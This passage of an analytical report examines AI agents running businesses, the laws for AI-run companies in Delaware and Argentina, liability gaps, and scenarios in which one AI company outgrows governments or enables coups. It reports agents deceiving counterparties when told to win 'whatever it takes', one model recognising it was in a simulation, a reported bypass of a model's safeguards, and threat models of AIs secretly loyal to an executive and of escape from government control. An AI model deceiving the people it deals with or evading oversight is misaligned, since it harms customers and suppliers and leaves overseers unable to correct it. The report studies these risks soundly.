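These results call for caution. "Whatever it takes" is close to an invitation to play dirty, and a model could treat the exercise as a game, much as an honest person may bluff at poker without cheating in business. This is particularly so if the model notices that nobody real is losing money, and Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replies, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a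 video game from reality. He has a point, because an agent that ignores real refund requests because it thinks they are part of a test does the same damage as one that means to cheat.

Anthropic's own tests were more favourable. In release documents published five days before the Arena results, the company reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be right, since a model may behave well in standard safety tests and badly in a year-long contest for money. An owner therefore can't infer much about how an agent will treat her suppliers from a low deception score in the developer's tests.

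The agents in real shops had nearly the opposite problem: they were too lenient. Claudius gave away stock, and Luna put up with a persistently late worker for months. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius act more like a friend who wants to be nice than a businessman. Petersson told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so this leniency might not last. The real shops differed from the simulation in several ways, including the model, the prompt and the presence of real customers, and any of these could explain the contrast. To isolate the effect of the prompt, researchers could run the same model in the same simulated market twice, telling it once to make a profit and once to do whatever it takes.

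### Managing people by software

Andon Market has a handful of employees, but much larger companies already use software to direct people. The sociologist Jerry Davis uses the term "algorithmic corporation" for a company in which algorithms do the coordinating that managers used to do. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms come close to this with their drivers, who can work for months without speaking to a manager. Software selects which driver to offer a trip, calculates the fare, collects the customer's rating and may suspend the driver's account.

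These platforms still aren't AI-run companies as defined here, because people make the decisions that govern the rest. Executives choose the commission and which cities to enter, engineers rewrite the formula that allocates trips, and a board can dismiss the chief executive. The company keeps all four abilities of oversight over its software, but drivers have much less oversight. They may not be able to see how the software set a fare, and they can refuse a trip but not the pricing rule. One driver's refusal has very little effect on the company, because the app offers the trip to somebody else.

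A company can weaken its workers' power to refuse orders while still relying on their labour, by making each worker easy to replace. Workers could recover some of that power by logging off together. Unlike the dispatch software, Luna chooses products, writes policies and picks staff, which platforms mostly leave to salaried managers. If a company combined the two, software would direct its drivers and AI agents would fill its middle management. The only people able to refuse an order from the top would be a few executives and the engineers who maintain the system.

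### From a small shop to a large firm

None of these trials was nearly as hard as running such a company. The sums were small, and Andon Labs covered the losses. In the simulation, a supplier can cheat the agent but can't sue it, and no worker can fall ill or join a union. Many of the customers in the real trials came out of curiosity or, at Anthropic, to see what they could trick the agent into doing. Andon Labs also benefits from the attention. Barmann calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing, though he thinks it may be an early sign of how ordinary businesses will work.

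Some of the failures probably make AI look worse than it is. In August 2026 Luna was still using Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had released the more capable Opus 5 in July. Anthropic hadn't trained Claudius specifically to run a shop, and simple additions such as a record of costs prevented many of its losses.

The evidence from harder tasks is mixed. The Vending-Bench runs show that an agent can run a simple business coherently through thousands of messages, so the length of the job is no longer the main obstacle. Agents have more trouble with varied work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that by August 2026 Opus 5 had the best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of whether models can complete business workflows, with only 43.5% of the tasks completed. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into games they have never played and rates how efficiently they learn the rules, it scored 30.2%, almost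 four times the next-best model's score. That improvement matters because companies constantly face problems that nobody has written a procedure for.

Anthropic points out that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, as long as it matches human performance at a lower cost. Human managers also forget policies and order too much bread. But mistakes can do more harm in a larger company. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 99% of them right. The ten bad ones might leave a café with surplus napkins and no sandwiches for a few days, but at a large manufacturer one of them might be an illegal contract or an unsafe product. For now, it makes sense to let agents handle routine decisions and have people approve the few that would be hard to reverse, which is roughly what Anthropic and Andon Labs did.

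That arrangement costs money, and an owner under pressure from competitors may be tempted to drop it. A better test of whether AI can run a company would be a business that covered its own costs for several years, against human-run rivals, with nobody approving its purchases. Skyfall AI's plan to buy a working business would be closer to this test than a subsidised shop. In September 2026 Andon Labs also opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses for its own experiments, so that other owners can hand a business to agents with access to email, telephone and banking. A team of researchers watches what Luna does at Andon Market because that is the purpose of the shop, but an owner who signs up for Pion to save time has much less reason to watch the agents.

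## Does the law allow a company with no human in charge?

An owner in the United States can already let an AI agent make a company's decisions, as long as a person or an ordinary company remains responsible for the results. At Andon Market, for example, an agent chooses the staff and Andon Labs employs them. It is much less clear whether a company could exist with no one responsible for it. In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed new kinds of company for AI agents to manage, and both proposals depend on people more than the headlines suggested.

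### What a company is

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. The bicycle shop's company owns the frames, rents the warehouse and owes money to the suppliers. A customer hurt by faulty brakes sues the company. If the owner put $50,000 into it, she can normally lose that $50,000 but not her house. This protection, called limited liability, lets people invest in a business without watching every decision.

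The law is also written on the assumption that somebody is in charge. A corporation's directors owe it duties of care and loyalty, and a court can make them pay if they break those duties. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that directors must be human in Delaware. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. It has members instead of shareholders, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out who manages it and how.

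### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, thought this flexibility went further than legislators had realised. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), he argued that existing US law might already let software control a company. His method has four steps.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
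3. She resigns as a member.
4. The company carries on without members, and the agreement still governs what it does.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because the model law doesn't list it among the rules an agreement may not change.

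Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), think Bayern's route fails. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is odd to suppose it stays in force once there are none. Legislators made LLCs flexible so that owners could arrange their own affairs, and a judge might well refuse to read that flexibility as permission to have no owners. The statute's literal wording favors Bayern and its purpose favors his critics, so the existence of a company set up this way would depend on which a judge gave more weight.

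A milder form of the idea has survived in a 2023 paper in the journal *Science*, which, according to Stan (2026) in *Delaware AIC*, looked at the law of several states and found no clear bar to AI-run companies. This is weaker than saying the law allows them, and a bank or supplier might reasonably want more certainty before signing a contract.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading but warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that a ban would work. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to a more permissive place. States that earn fees from registrations have a reason to be permissive.

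Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in corporate taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The official promoting the state's plan for AI-run companies has mentioned the fees such companies could bring in. This supports LoPucki's point about competition between states, although the plan has drawn a threat of federal legislation, which could stop that competition.

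### Delaware's draft

The plan began with Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution directing the state's AI commission and Secretary of State to design a supervised trial for AI agents. Spotlight Delaware reported that a committee proposed a bill in June 2026. The bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

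An AIC has exactly one member, which provides the money and receives the profits. The member can be a person or a Delaware business, but only businesses can apply during the trial. One AIC can't be the member of another, which prevents a chain of AI-run companies with no person or ordinary business at the end. An AI agent manages the company day to day "without routine human supervision or intervention". It can make contracts and buy property for the company, and decide when to pay profits to the member. The company must keep to a written statement of purpose, which can cover any lawful purpose except banking.

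To join the trial, a business describes what it wants to test, the risks to outsiders, how it would shut the test down, and which state rules it wants lifted. It must swear that it is technically able to switch the agent off. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, normally decides within 30 days. An agency can veto any exemption from the rules it enforces, and no business can be exempted from criminal or consumer protection law. Each test can last up to 24 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

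The draft also allows the company to deal only with a "counterparty" during a test, and defines this as an organisation and not an individual. Read literally, this would let an AI-run bicycle company supply other shops but not sell a bicycle to a cyclist. The company must tell each counterparty in advance that the test is temporary, that the state doesn't endorse it, and that the member has limited liability.

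That protection depends on the company having enough money. Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by a minimum that the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. The draft gives no figure. Even if the company has enough money, the member is liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business outside its stated purpose when the member knew, or should have known, that this was happening.

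Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and a company run by software could say that it knew and intended nothing. One provision of the draft would help anyone suing such a company by presuming that the company knows whatever its agent has stored or can work out, and that the agent intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in the Fortune commentary *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a legal form makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives people a definite entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. Neither is a neutral judge, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee, and John Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection for members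 too generous and poorly justified.

Baker's criticism is persuasive because someone harmed by a business's AI agent can already sue the business. An ordinary LLC also limits its owners' liability, but courts sometimes ignore that limit when the company is merely its owner's instrument. The draft would make that harder. If the company had enough money when the harm occurred, showing that it was the member's instrument would not by itself make the member liable.

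The public would see little of the trial. Companies would have to keep their records for two years after the trial ended and show them to the state on request, but the draft exempts what they submit from Delaware's public records law. The state could share the records with other agencies, auditors and grand juries. The committee would publish a final report within six months of the last test, leaving out confidential material. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company may have to hand over trade secrets, but a journalist who wanted to know how often the agents had broken the law would have to rely on court cases and the committee's account.

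On November 19, 2026, the Delaware bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. On October 26, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, had asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement.

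### Argentina's bill

President Javier Milei of Argentina wanted to go further, and in May 2026 he sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes his plan for a "non-human corporation", operated by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders are optional. Any ultimate owners would have to disclose who they are.

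Milei argues that without limited liability, nobody will set up a business run by unpredictable AI. He cites a 2023 case in which a US federal court found that a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through software rules recorded on a blockchain, could count as a general partnership. Partners in a general partnership are personally liable for its debts, so members of a DAO could owe money for what the software did, even if they thought they had only joined a piece of software. Milei takes the case as a reason to create a new legal form. The case also shows that courts may hold the people behind a venture liable when it has no recognised legal form.

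Argentina's draft bill on AI-run companies still requires humans, according to legal analyses reported in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the bill's most autonomous format, modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a company must have a human legal representative for any act that needs a person's signature. It must also have a human promoter, who sets up the company and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

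Neither requirement guarantees much oversight. A representative can sign documents without understanding the system that produced them. The promoter's liability might not cover a loss that the company caused three years later. If there are no shareholders, nobody has a financial stake in noticing that the company is run badly, and nobody has the power shareholders usually have to dismiss the management.

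Senators raised some of these problems at a committee hearing in June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists concerns about responsibility, state control, money laundering and jobs. The government revived the stalled debate on August 11, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026). A week later, Senator Daniel Bensusán was still objecting that nobody would be held responsible for harm, according to *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (La Arena, 2026).

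The government then gave way. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised to require a responsible human or legal person in every automated company. On August 20 the bill was still in committee, awaiting the new wording. The wording matters because a "legal person" can be another company. Bullrich spoke of human beings taking responsibility, but she also said management should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. If a company can fill that role, there could be several companies between the automated company and the nearest human.

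### When the company cannot pay

A victim first has to find out whose AI did the damage. Arbel and colleagues imagine a woman in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent authorised the connection.

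Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy called an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Its actions have legal effect only if they carry a digital certificate unique to the company. Investigators could therefore trace a contract or payment to a human owner, however many copies of an agent had worked on it. They also expect the threat of damages to influence the agents themselves, because agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that kept paying damages would have less of both.

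This threat is weak if the company has little to lose, and an owner can arrange that. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many companies with very little money in each (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

If an owner divides $5 million equally among 100 companies and one of them causes a loss of $10 million, the victims can collect that company's $50,000, or 0.5% of the loss. If the owner had kept all the money in one company, the victims could have collected $5 million, or half.

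Splitting the business also gives the owner less reason to pay for safety. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one of the companies causes such a loss, and a safety check costing $200,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the check is worth its cost to society. An owner with one company risks losing 5% of $5 million, or $250,000 a year, and so buys the check. An owner with 100 companies risks only $2,500 a year and doesn't buy it. Delaware's proposed tax of $1,000 a year per company would add $99,000 a year to the cost of splitting the business, which is still less than the cost of the check.

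Delaware's draft has some defences. During the trial, the committee could reject an application for 100 thinly funded companies. The member must also keep adding money so that the company stays adequately funded, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Taken literally, the duty could require the member to cover the full $10 million, because the company's debts would now exceed its assets. But another clause makes the company's debts solely its own, and a court would have to decide which clause prevailed. Zucca's more direct solution is to add up liability across all companies under common control. In the example, the victims could then recover from the whole $5 million.

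Combining the companies' assets doesn't help the victims if all the companies fail together. Suppose the 100 companies use the same AI model, and a defect in it leads each to cause a $10 million loss in the same week. The losses total $1 billion, but the companies still have only $5 million between them, so the victims again recover 0.5%. Insurers would also struggle to cover the losses, since they rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time.

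Capital rules can fail to cover such a disaster. Zucca mentions an insurance regulation standard that a firm should hold enough capital to stay solvent with 99.5% probability, or in 199 years out of 200. If a shared defect has a 1 in 250 chance of causing the disaster each year, a company can meet the standard without holding any capital against the disaster.

The developer of the model is best placed to find the defect, but Zucca calculates that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm. He concludes that developers would have to bear nearly all of the losses that companies using their models can't pay. Lenders who bundle loans and sell them to investors, by comparison, must keep at least 5% of the risk. If developers bore only 5% of the unpaid losses in the example, they would pay about $50 million, and the victims would still be short by more than $900 million.

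Courts would find it hard to decide which losses come from a defect. If an owner tells an agent to do whatever it takes to make money and the agent cheats customers, the developer will blame the instruction and the owner will blame the model. But the developer can correct a fault in all 100 companies at once, which no single owner can do, so it makes sense for the developer to bear much of the cost.

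### What people could still do

Paying for harm afterwards is different from preventing it, and the proposals vary in how far they preserve the four abilities of oversight. Bayern's company without members would leave its founder with none of them. Courts and regulators that knew the company existed could still investigate it, block its transactions or dissolve it.

Delaware's draft protects *see* and *replace* best. The agent must document all its actions, and the member can read any of the company's records. Since the agent writes much of those records, a careful owner would also want bank statements and reports from customers. The member can retrain the agent, appoint a different one or close the company at any time. The state can order the company to dissolve if it breaks the law or harms residents. But the member can't keep a human manager. If the company loses its agent, the member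 may run it for only 30 days before appointing another agent.

The draft does less to protect the member's power to *refuse*. It puts the agent in charge of the business and doesn't let the operating agreement change that, so a clause requiring the member's approval for every contract above $10,000 might be invalid. The member could narrow the company's purpose or train the agent to ask first. The draft also adds no special power to *reverse* the agent's actions. If the agent signs a ten-year contract, the business behind it must fulfil the contract or find someone else to do so, even after the trial ends.

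Of the four abilities, Argentina's original bill kept only a narrow form of *refuse*, because the representative could decline to sign acts that needed a human signature. It was unclear who could replace the agent in a company without shareholders. The promised amendment could restore all four abilities if it gives a competent person access to the system and the authority to stop it. It could also lead to people each representing hundreds of automated companies for a small fee, with no time to check any of them.

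## Could one AI-run company outgrow its rivals and its government?

Delaware can dissolve a company that breaks the law because the state is much stronger than the company. States have nearly always had this advantage. Even the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India, eventually lost its territory to the British government. An AI-run company might escape its government's control if it grew far larger than any company today, or if the government came to depend on it for protection.

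### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another. He answered that using a market costs money. A bicycle shop owner can buy brake pads from a supplier, but she has to find one, agree a price and inspect the deliveries. Suppose that costs her $10,000 a year for each kind of part or service she buys. If managing her own brake-pad workshop would cost only $8,000, she should open one. But each addition makes the business harder to manage. A tyre workshop might then cost $9,500 to manage and a paint shop $11,000, so she would add the tyre workshop and pay another firm to do the painting. On Coase's account, a firm stops growing when organising one more activity itself would cost more than buying it from another firm.

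Managing gets harder as a company grows, partly because head office doesn't know enough. Friedrich Hayek made this argument in 1945 against economists who thought a planning board could run a whole economy. He wrote that good decisions need "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper may know that a lorry is leaving half empty this afternoon or that a regular customer only likes peppermint ice cream. Nobody writes most of this down, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the centre, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to decide.

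Another reason is that staff have their own aims. A branch manager who wants an easy year may hide how much her branch could sell. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and firms spend heavily on audits, bonuses and supervisors to contain it.

### Workers who share one aim

AI might remove most of these conflicts. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) imagines a company whose workers are all AIs that do what the chief executive wants. Such an AI branch manager would have no reason to hide how much the branch could sell. The costs of coordinating people rise faster than their number, so Dai expects a company without these conflicts to grow much larger than a human one.

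Such a company could also gain more from mergers. Suppose a country has one frame maker, which spends $200 on each frame, and one bicycle shop, whose only cost is the frames. The shop sells 100 bicycles a day, minus one for every $10 in the price. As separate companies, each adds its own margin. The frame maker earns most by charging $600 a frame. The shop then earns most by charging $800 a bicycle, and sells 20. Together they make $12,000 a day. If they merge and the shop gets its frames at cost, the most profitable price for a bicycle is $600. The merged company sells 40 bicycles and makes $16,000 a day, and each bicycle sells for $200 less.

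Human conglomerates can lose gains like these to internal politics. Dai thinks a company of AI copies would keep the gains. Judging by output alone, Dai sees no reason why one AI shouldn't control everything. Some governments might reach the same conclusion and put all their country's productive resources under one AI.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found much of this compelling but thought it was mainly a reason to worry about governments, because laws already stop companies from gaining too much power. Dai replied that countries restrict monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that if AI made them efficient, a country that kept the restrictions would fall behind its rivals. Shah asked what, other than a military threat, would force a slower-growing country to lift its restrictions if its voters were content. Dai accepted that fear of concentrated power would still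 create political resistance. He pointed out that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about predicting the future from theory.

Two copies of a model may have the same training but different instructions. If one is told to cut stock and the other to raise sales, they will clash much as human departments do. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, as Claudius and its AI boss did in Anthropic's office shop. In a company that ran a tenth of the economy, a shared mistake could affect every branch at once.

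In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies plan products, review code and negotiate with suppliers. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they all learn, whereas the human Pichai has to rely on filtered reports. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for the central AI alone, though he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

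Patel doesn't think one company would inevitably take over the economy. A company's internal plans can drift from reality, and profits and losses in a competitive market show when they have. A company with no competitors would lose much of that information. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling management, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Shareholders could still vote to replace the managers, but they might not know enough to tell when they should.

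AI also makes markets cheaper to use, which favors smaller firms. If an agent can find a brake-pad supplier, negotiate the price and check the deliveries for $50 a year, the bicycle shop has little reason to make its own pads. Coase's theory predicts larger firms only if AI lowers the cost of managing more than it lowers the cost of buying.

### Moving knowledge to head office

AI could also weaken Hayek's objection to central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and a group of local managers, who might run a chain of cafés. As long as only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes to eat, the chain produces more if she owns her café, because ownership gives her a stronger reason to learn. Once AI can record this knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership produces more whenever

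λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number of them whose information headquarters can process. λ measures the gain from coordination, so if λ is 2, effort is worth twice as much in a café that headquarters coordinates with the others. α is the share of her effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters.

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to be above 12 to meet the condition if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, which is implausibly high. If it can follow 50, λ has to be above 2.4, and if it can follow all 100, a λ of just over 1.2 is enough. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, so even a small gain from coordination can justify central control. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also do better in some cases where λ falls short.

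Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Older computer systems have had some of these effects. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain told each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

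These trends fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because retail changed in many other ways during those decades. They also fall far short of one company dominating the world. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons for decisions to stay local, including rare situations with little data, communication delays, competition law and people's wish for a human judge or pilot. They expect the technical reasons to apply to a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

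In his thought experiment *Max*, the legal scholar Edward Parson imagines an AI of that name that runs a whole economy with unlimited computing power. Parson thinks that if Max told every producer how much to make, it would still fail for one of the reasons Soviet-style planning did. The people running the factories would have their own interests, and more computing power wouldn't change that. He considers it more promising to let markets keep setting prices and have Max adjust them with taxes and subsidies, for example to make polluters pay for the damage they cause.

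Dai's company of AI copies might solve the problem with factory managers, but not a similar problem with customers. A customer who expects to pay whatever she says a bicycle is worth to her has a reason to give a low figure. Parson's preferred system also still has many separate businesses, so even if an AI could coordinate an economy very well, it wouldn't follow that one company should own everything.

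### From half a percent to half the world

Suppose an AI-run company overcomes all these limits. It starts with 0.5% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the output of everyone else grows by 5% a year. After *t* years its share is

s(t) = 0.005 × 2^t / (0.005 × 2^t + 0.995 × 1.05^t)

The company's share reaches one half when it produces as much as everyone else combined. This happens when (2/1.05)^t = 199, so *t* = ln 199 / ln(2/1.05), or about 8.2 years. Most of the rise comes late, with the company's share of world output going from 1.8% after two years to 6% after four, 19% after six and 47% after eight. A government that didn't worry until the company reached 6% would have about four years to act before it reached half.

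The eight-year figure depends on the company doubling every year. If it grew by 20% a year, still remarkable for such a large company, it would need about 40 years. If it doubled every year for four years and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, its share would stay at 6%.

World GDP is about $110 trillion, so the company would start with output of $550 billion a year. In the eighth year alone it would have to add $70 trillion, almost two-thirds of current world GDP.

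The company would need enough chips, electricity, factories and raw materials to keep doubling. Many of these would come from other companies, which could raise their prices and keep much of the gain. The chipmaker TSMC would be especially well placed to do so.

The company would also need buyers for its output. Everyone else's production would rise by only 48% over the eight years, so the company couldn't rely on them to buy hundreds of times as much from it. Most of the new output would have to go to the company's owners or into its own expansion.

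Prices would also have to not fall much, and a company that floods the market with goods or AI services lowers their price. If it produced twice as much each year but its prices fell by 40%, the value of its output would rise by only 20%, and the eight years would become 40.

Buying other companies would avoid some of these limits, because a merger increases a company's share of output without new factories. But governments can block mergers. US law prohibits those that may substantially reduce competition, and Dai wonders whether this covers mergers between monopolies in unrelated industries, which never competed with each other. Shah guesses that the authorities would find a way to apply the law as intended, although neither is a competition lawyer.

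### A lead of a few months

A company might need far less than half of world output to overpower a government. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes a way this could happen that depends on an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

The case that one AI-run company could outgrow its rivals and its government rests on how quickly AI's capacity for research is growing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, its growth would drive growth in the combined total. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

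For the last couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. At the current pace, a lead that small gives a company little power, because customers can easily switch. But if AI made AI research ten times faster, a five-month lead would equal about four years of progress at today's pace. That is roughly the gap between the barely coherent language models of 2019 and those of early 2023, which could answer questions fluently on almost any subject.

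Cotra argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, governments will need AI to protect people from hacking, fraud and armed drones that use AI. If one company's AI were far better than all the others, the police and the army would have to rely on that company, even for protection against its own AI. If the company secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra says, it would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI to anyone and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

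A government in that position would keep its legal authority but could lose the practical ability to oversee the company. To see what the AI was doing, the government would need tools as capable as the AI, and only the company would have them. The government also couldn't replace the AI without leaving itself undefended.

Cotra acknowledges that her argument depends on how fast the explosion is. If rivals speed up too, they reach the leader's current level a few months later, so the leader has only those months to turn its advantage into something lasting, such as a weapon. A new weapon needs factories and tests as well as a design, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields that need slow or expensive experiments much less than mathematics and computer science. Rivals also need less computing power to catch up than the leader needed to get ahead, because the amount required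 to train a model to a given level has been falling by a factor of about three each year.

But slow institutions could also hurt the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US regulators, though trying to move quickly, held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If a company had a five-month lead, a month would be a large part of the government's time to respond.

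One of Cotra's readers, who comments as Linch, thinks the government is more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and control how they train and release their models. This seems right if the government sees the danger in time, since it would have good reason to act while it was still stronger. Whoever controlled the government would then hold the power.

### Growth behind closed doors

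The government might not see the danger in time, because AI companies have their most capable systems before anyone else can use them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a company can use such a system to automate its own research, which helps the leading company extend its lead. It may then release less to protect that lead. They warn that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside detecting it.

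A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales that could have paid for more chips, and it still has to buy chips and electricity in quantities that suppliers would notice. Investors may accept the lost sales for a while if they expect an enormous reward. Cotra would prevent such secrecy by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

Existing law may cover internal use of AI better than it seems to. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, many of which regulate the "deployment" of AI. They found that in most cases the word could cover more than a public or commercial release. But regulators can't enforce such a rule against a model they don't know about, unless the company or an employee reports it.

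### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government overruled a leading AI company in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter on June 12 ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for all customers.

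The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

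It was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government probably used a power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. He finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. A foreign customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself, and it is unclear whether the law treats such use as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology.

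The government lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The episode had probably already influenced a competitor. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release.

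This is good evidence that in 2026 the US government could still stop a leading AI company from selling a product, even when the company objected. Anthropic obeyed a letter that gave no details of the security concern. It had offices, staff and customers within the government's reach, and it had said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. A company that wanted to escape control might not have obeyed, but it would have been just as exposed to fines, prosecutions and police.

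The episode is weaker evidence about the situation Cotra describes. The government could do without Fable 5 because other companies had models that were nearly as good. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the ban was hard to maintain for the same reason. If Fable 5 had been far ahead of every other model and the army had depended on it, switching it off could have harmed the government more than the company. The order also did little to limit internal use. Anthropic described it as covering foreign nationals, so the company's American staff could presumably have kept using both models for research.

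Other governments had no say in this, even though their citizens also lost access. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said this kind of thing can happen "with overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). If a Canadian hospital had built its scheduling around Fable, it would have depended on decisions by Anthropic and the US Commerce Department that Canada's government could not overrule.

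In the United States, only the president's administration has so far had the power to stop a model. An executive order of June 2 stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models, but the letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still hadn't published its supposedly voluntary framework for new models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he warns that under secret rules an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and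 deny it to the other party.

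## Could a ruler govern through AI without human checks?

A government that can switch off a company's AI is a check on the company, but the government also needs a check. Soldiers and officials provide much of it because they can refuse the government's orders.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize a country without these people's help, even in an established democracy. This would take AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as military strategy, weapons design and public administration, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. Nobody has built such systems yet. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if they ran as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times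 as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The efficiency assumption may be far too generous, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would equal 5 million workers, more than the civilian staff of the US federal government.

### Whose refusal would disappear

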